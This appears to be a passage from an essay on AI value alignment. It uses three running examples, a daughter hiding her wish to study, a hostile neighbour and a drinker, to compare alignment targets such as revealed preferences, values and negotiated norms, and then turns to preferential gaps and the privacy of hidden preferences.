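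The neighbour can't say at a town meeting that he hates the family. He may complain about parking instead, and the town can respond by painting more spaces. His motives may be as bad as before, but he can only ask for something milder. Elster later called this effect the civilising force of hypocrisy.

People may also hold different preferences in different roles. Goodin describes Thai villagers whose votes on public works differed from what they had said beforehand, because the needs of the community became more important to them during the discussion. An AI that treated the earlier, private answers as the true ones would discard what the villagers had learned from each other. The people who rejected more unfair offers when training an AI may also have been answering as citizens rather than as players.

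Public debate works much less well for the daughter. In her town, the arguments that sound public-spirited are about duty to the family, and she can't challenge them without revealing what she privately wants. If many others in the town secretly agree with her, as Kuran's theory allows, the debate will produce polished arguments for a norm that few people want. Publicity can help when the shared standards are decent, as in the neighbour's case, but debate alone doesn't make them decent.

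### Six things an AI could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment and raises a problem with each. The table applies them to the daughter, the neighbour and the drinker, who are not Gabriel's examples.

| The AI follows | Daughter | Neighbour | Drinker | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Doesn't apply | Welcomes the family | Orders nothing | Following them literally can produce what nobody wanted |
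| Expressed intentions | Doesn't apply | Welcomes the family | Orders nothing | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical |
| Revealed preferences, observed in secret | Applies | Harasses the family | Orders a bottle | People want things that harm themselves or others |
| Informed preferences | Probably applies | May still harass them | Probably orders nothing | Full information is compatible with any goal |
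| Interests | Applies if it is safe | Leaves them alone, if their interests count too | Orders nothing | Having an interest in something doesn't give a person a right to it |
| Values | Depends on whose values | Leaves them alone, under most moral views | Probably orders nothing | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

The secret choice gives the right answer only for the daughter, and even that depends on what she has come to expect from life. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. If the daughter had never imagined that she could study, she might not want to, even in secret. An AI comparing her public and private answers would find no self-censorship, even though the norm would have harmed her more.

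Gabriel favours the last row, values, which can combine several of the other targets. For example, an AI could let people direct it as they wish unless this would harm someone else. Gabriel thinks developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they don't need to find the true moral theory.

But an AI can only follow people's beliefs about values, as Gabriel acknowledges. He suggests it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, and in the daughter's town those beliefs condemn her. Asking what people would endorse on reflection is a better test, but researchers would have to learn the answer from people who may be afraid to give it.

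### Norms that people agree on

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and reject preferences as a target. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of those values and reasons. In their view, an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the AI should negotiate those standards.

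RLHF raters usually judge answers by standards such as truthfulness and instruction-following rather than by their own tastes. Correcting for those tastes would therefore make the ratings less accurate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a good general-purpose assistant. It would not assume it knows what its user wants, and it would sometimes put her values ahead of her immediate requests. It would let those values change without manipulating her, and it might refuse to harm others. Such an assistant would refuse to harass the family, would help the drinker keep his promise, and would leave the daughter room to change her mind.

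But a real negotiation in the daughter's town might produce a rule that assistants must not help women apply to university. The rule could have unanimous public support even if most residents privately opposed it. This may be the most serious objection to using agreed norms, because agreement can result from self-censorship. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that many norms are oppressive, and says that standards should be ones no stakeholder could reasonably reject. Where people haven't reached an agreement, an AI could follow the one they would hypothetically reach. But to work that out, it would have to know what each person would accept if she could speak freely, so it would still need private preferences as evidence, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject them as a target.

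One way to use that evidence would be to hold a secret ballot on the norm. A simple majority wouldn't be enough, since 60 hostile residents would outvote one family. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, or even a veto in some cases. With a veto, the daughter could block the rule against studying, and the family could block a rule that allowed harassment. The daughter's father might then claim that her studying harms him too, and someone would have to decide whether that kind of harm counts, which is a moral question that a ballot can't settle.

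Negotiation also takes time, meeting places and confidence, which some groups have more of than others. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods could therefore worsen existing inequalities. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF optimises a model against preferences as they were when the data was collected. If developers collected the data just before public support for a norm collapsed, the model would keep enforcing it after people had stopped supporting it even in public.

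### When there is no utility function to find

So far the daughter has had a definite private preference, but some people may not have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks poverty, and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap.

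A small bonus distinguishes a gap from a tie. If staying and leaving were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 for staying should settle the matter, but many people would find the choice just as hard as before.

Uncertainty over utility functions can't represent this. Every utility function $u$ gives each option a number, so for staying ($A$) and leaving ($B$),

$$P(u(A)>u(B))+P(u(A)<u(B))+P(u(A)=u(B))=1.$$

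The AI can be unsure which option she prefers or whether they are tied, but it assigns all its probability to these three cases. A gap therefore has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it.

This affects what the AI does. Suppose it thinks that staying is equally likely to be 10 units better or 10 units worse than leaving, and that a $100 bonus for staying is worth 0.1 units. Staying with the bonus is then better by 0.1 on average, so an AI that has to decide alone keeps her in the country because of $100. If it can ask her, it expects a truthful answer to be worth about 5 units, because it assumes she has a preference to report, so it may keep asking. If she names an option just to end the conversation, the AI treats her answer as evidence of a preference she doesn't have.

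Designers could avoid this by replacing each utility function with a list of functions, one for each value. She would then prefer one option to another only if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. In the example, staying might score 10 for freedom and 0.1 for security, while leaving scores 0 and 10. She prefers neither, and the $100 doesn't change that. The AI could then assign probabilities to different lists, so it could be uncertain whether she has a preference at all. This goes beyond the standard assistance game, in which every hypothesis is a single reward function.

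Spizzirri argues that such methods only postpone the problem. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values like freedom and security have no correct weights for the AI to learn. When it acts, it has to use some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody can answer every such question. This objection is strong for a system that moderates millions of posts, but weaker for a personal decision like emigrating, where the person should choose anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help the person understand the options and stay neutral about which is best. In these cases the AI still has a reason to defer as it learns more, because the person is making a choice, not reporting a fact it could have found elsewhere.

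It is harder to say how often gaps occur. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single utility function works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Li cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference couldn't explain, though carelessness can also make people's choices inconsistent. Self-censorship also makes gaps harder to count, because "I can't decide" is often a safe thing to say. If the daughter says it in front of her parents, she may have a preferential gap, or she may have made up her mind and be afraid to tell them.

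### A claim to keep a preference hidden

Even a correct and harmless inference can wrong the person it concerns. The daughter has decided who may know that she wants to study. If her assistant works it out and puts a university brochure on the family's screen, it takes that decision away from her and may put her in danger. The assistant would be acting on her true preference about education while ignoring her equally real preference for secrecy. A binding refusal wouldn't protect her if the suggestion had already revealed her wish.

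Inferences are also often wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 people hide a certain wish, and an AI detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 45 people correctly and 95 incorrectly. If being thought to have the wish is dangerous, most of the people the AI endangers never had it. Once people know that an AI looks for hidden preferences, they also have a reason to hide them from the AI, which makes its evidence worse.

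A complete ban on such inferences would go too far. People often guess what their friends would rather not say, and a tactful friend acts on the guess without mentioning it. An assistant that couldn't tell when a user was embarrassed would be clumsy and sometimes unkind. The claim to privacy is strongest when exposure could cause serious harm and the person hasn't asked for help. It is weaker when someone else is in danger, for example if the neighbour has begun planning an attack.

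Until the neighbour acts on his wish, he has much the same claim to privacy as the daughter. He has no claim to an AI's help with harassment, but an AI can refuse a harmful request without investigating his motives. Blocking harmful acts therefore has an advantage over Goodin's approach of filtering out harmful preferences, which requires identifying them first. Goodin could reply that an AI that never infers the neighbour's contempt gives it no weight either.

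Estimates about groups raise fewer problems. With randomised response, a developer could learn that about 60% of the women in a region would like to study while learning little about any one of them. The figure could still put the women at risk if it came from a small town, or if the authorities punished everyone. But the developer could act on it without singling anyone out, by having every assistant in the region offer all its users a private way to ask about education. The daughter could then decide for herself whether to use it.
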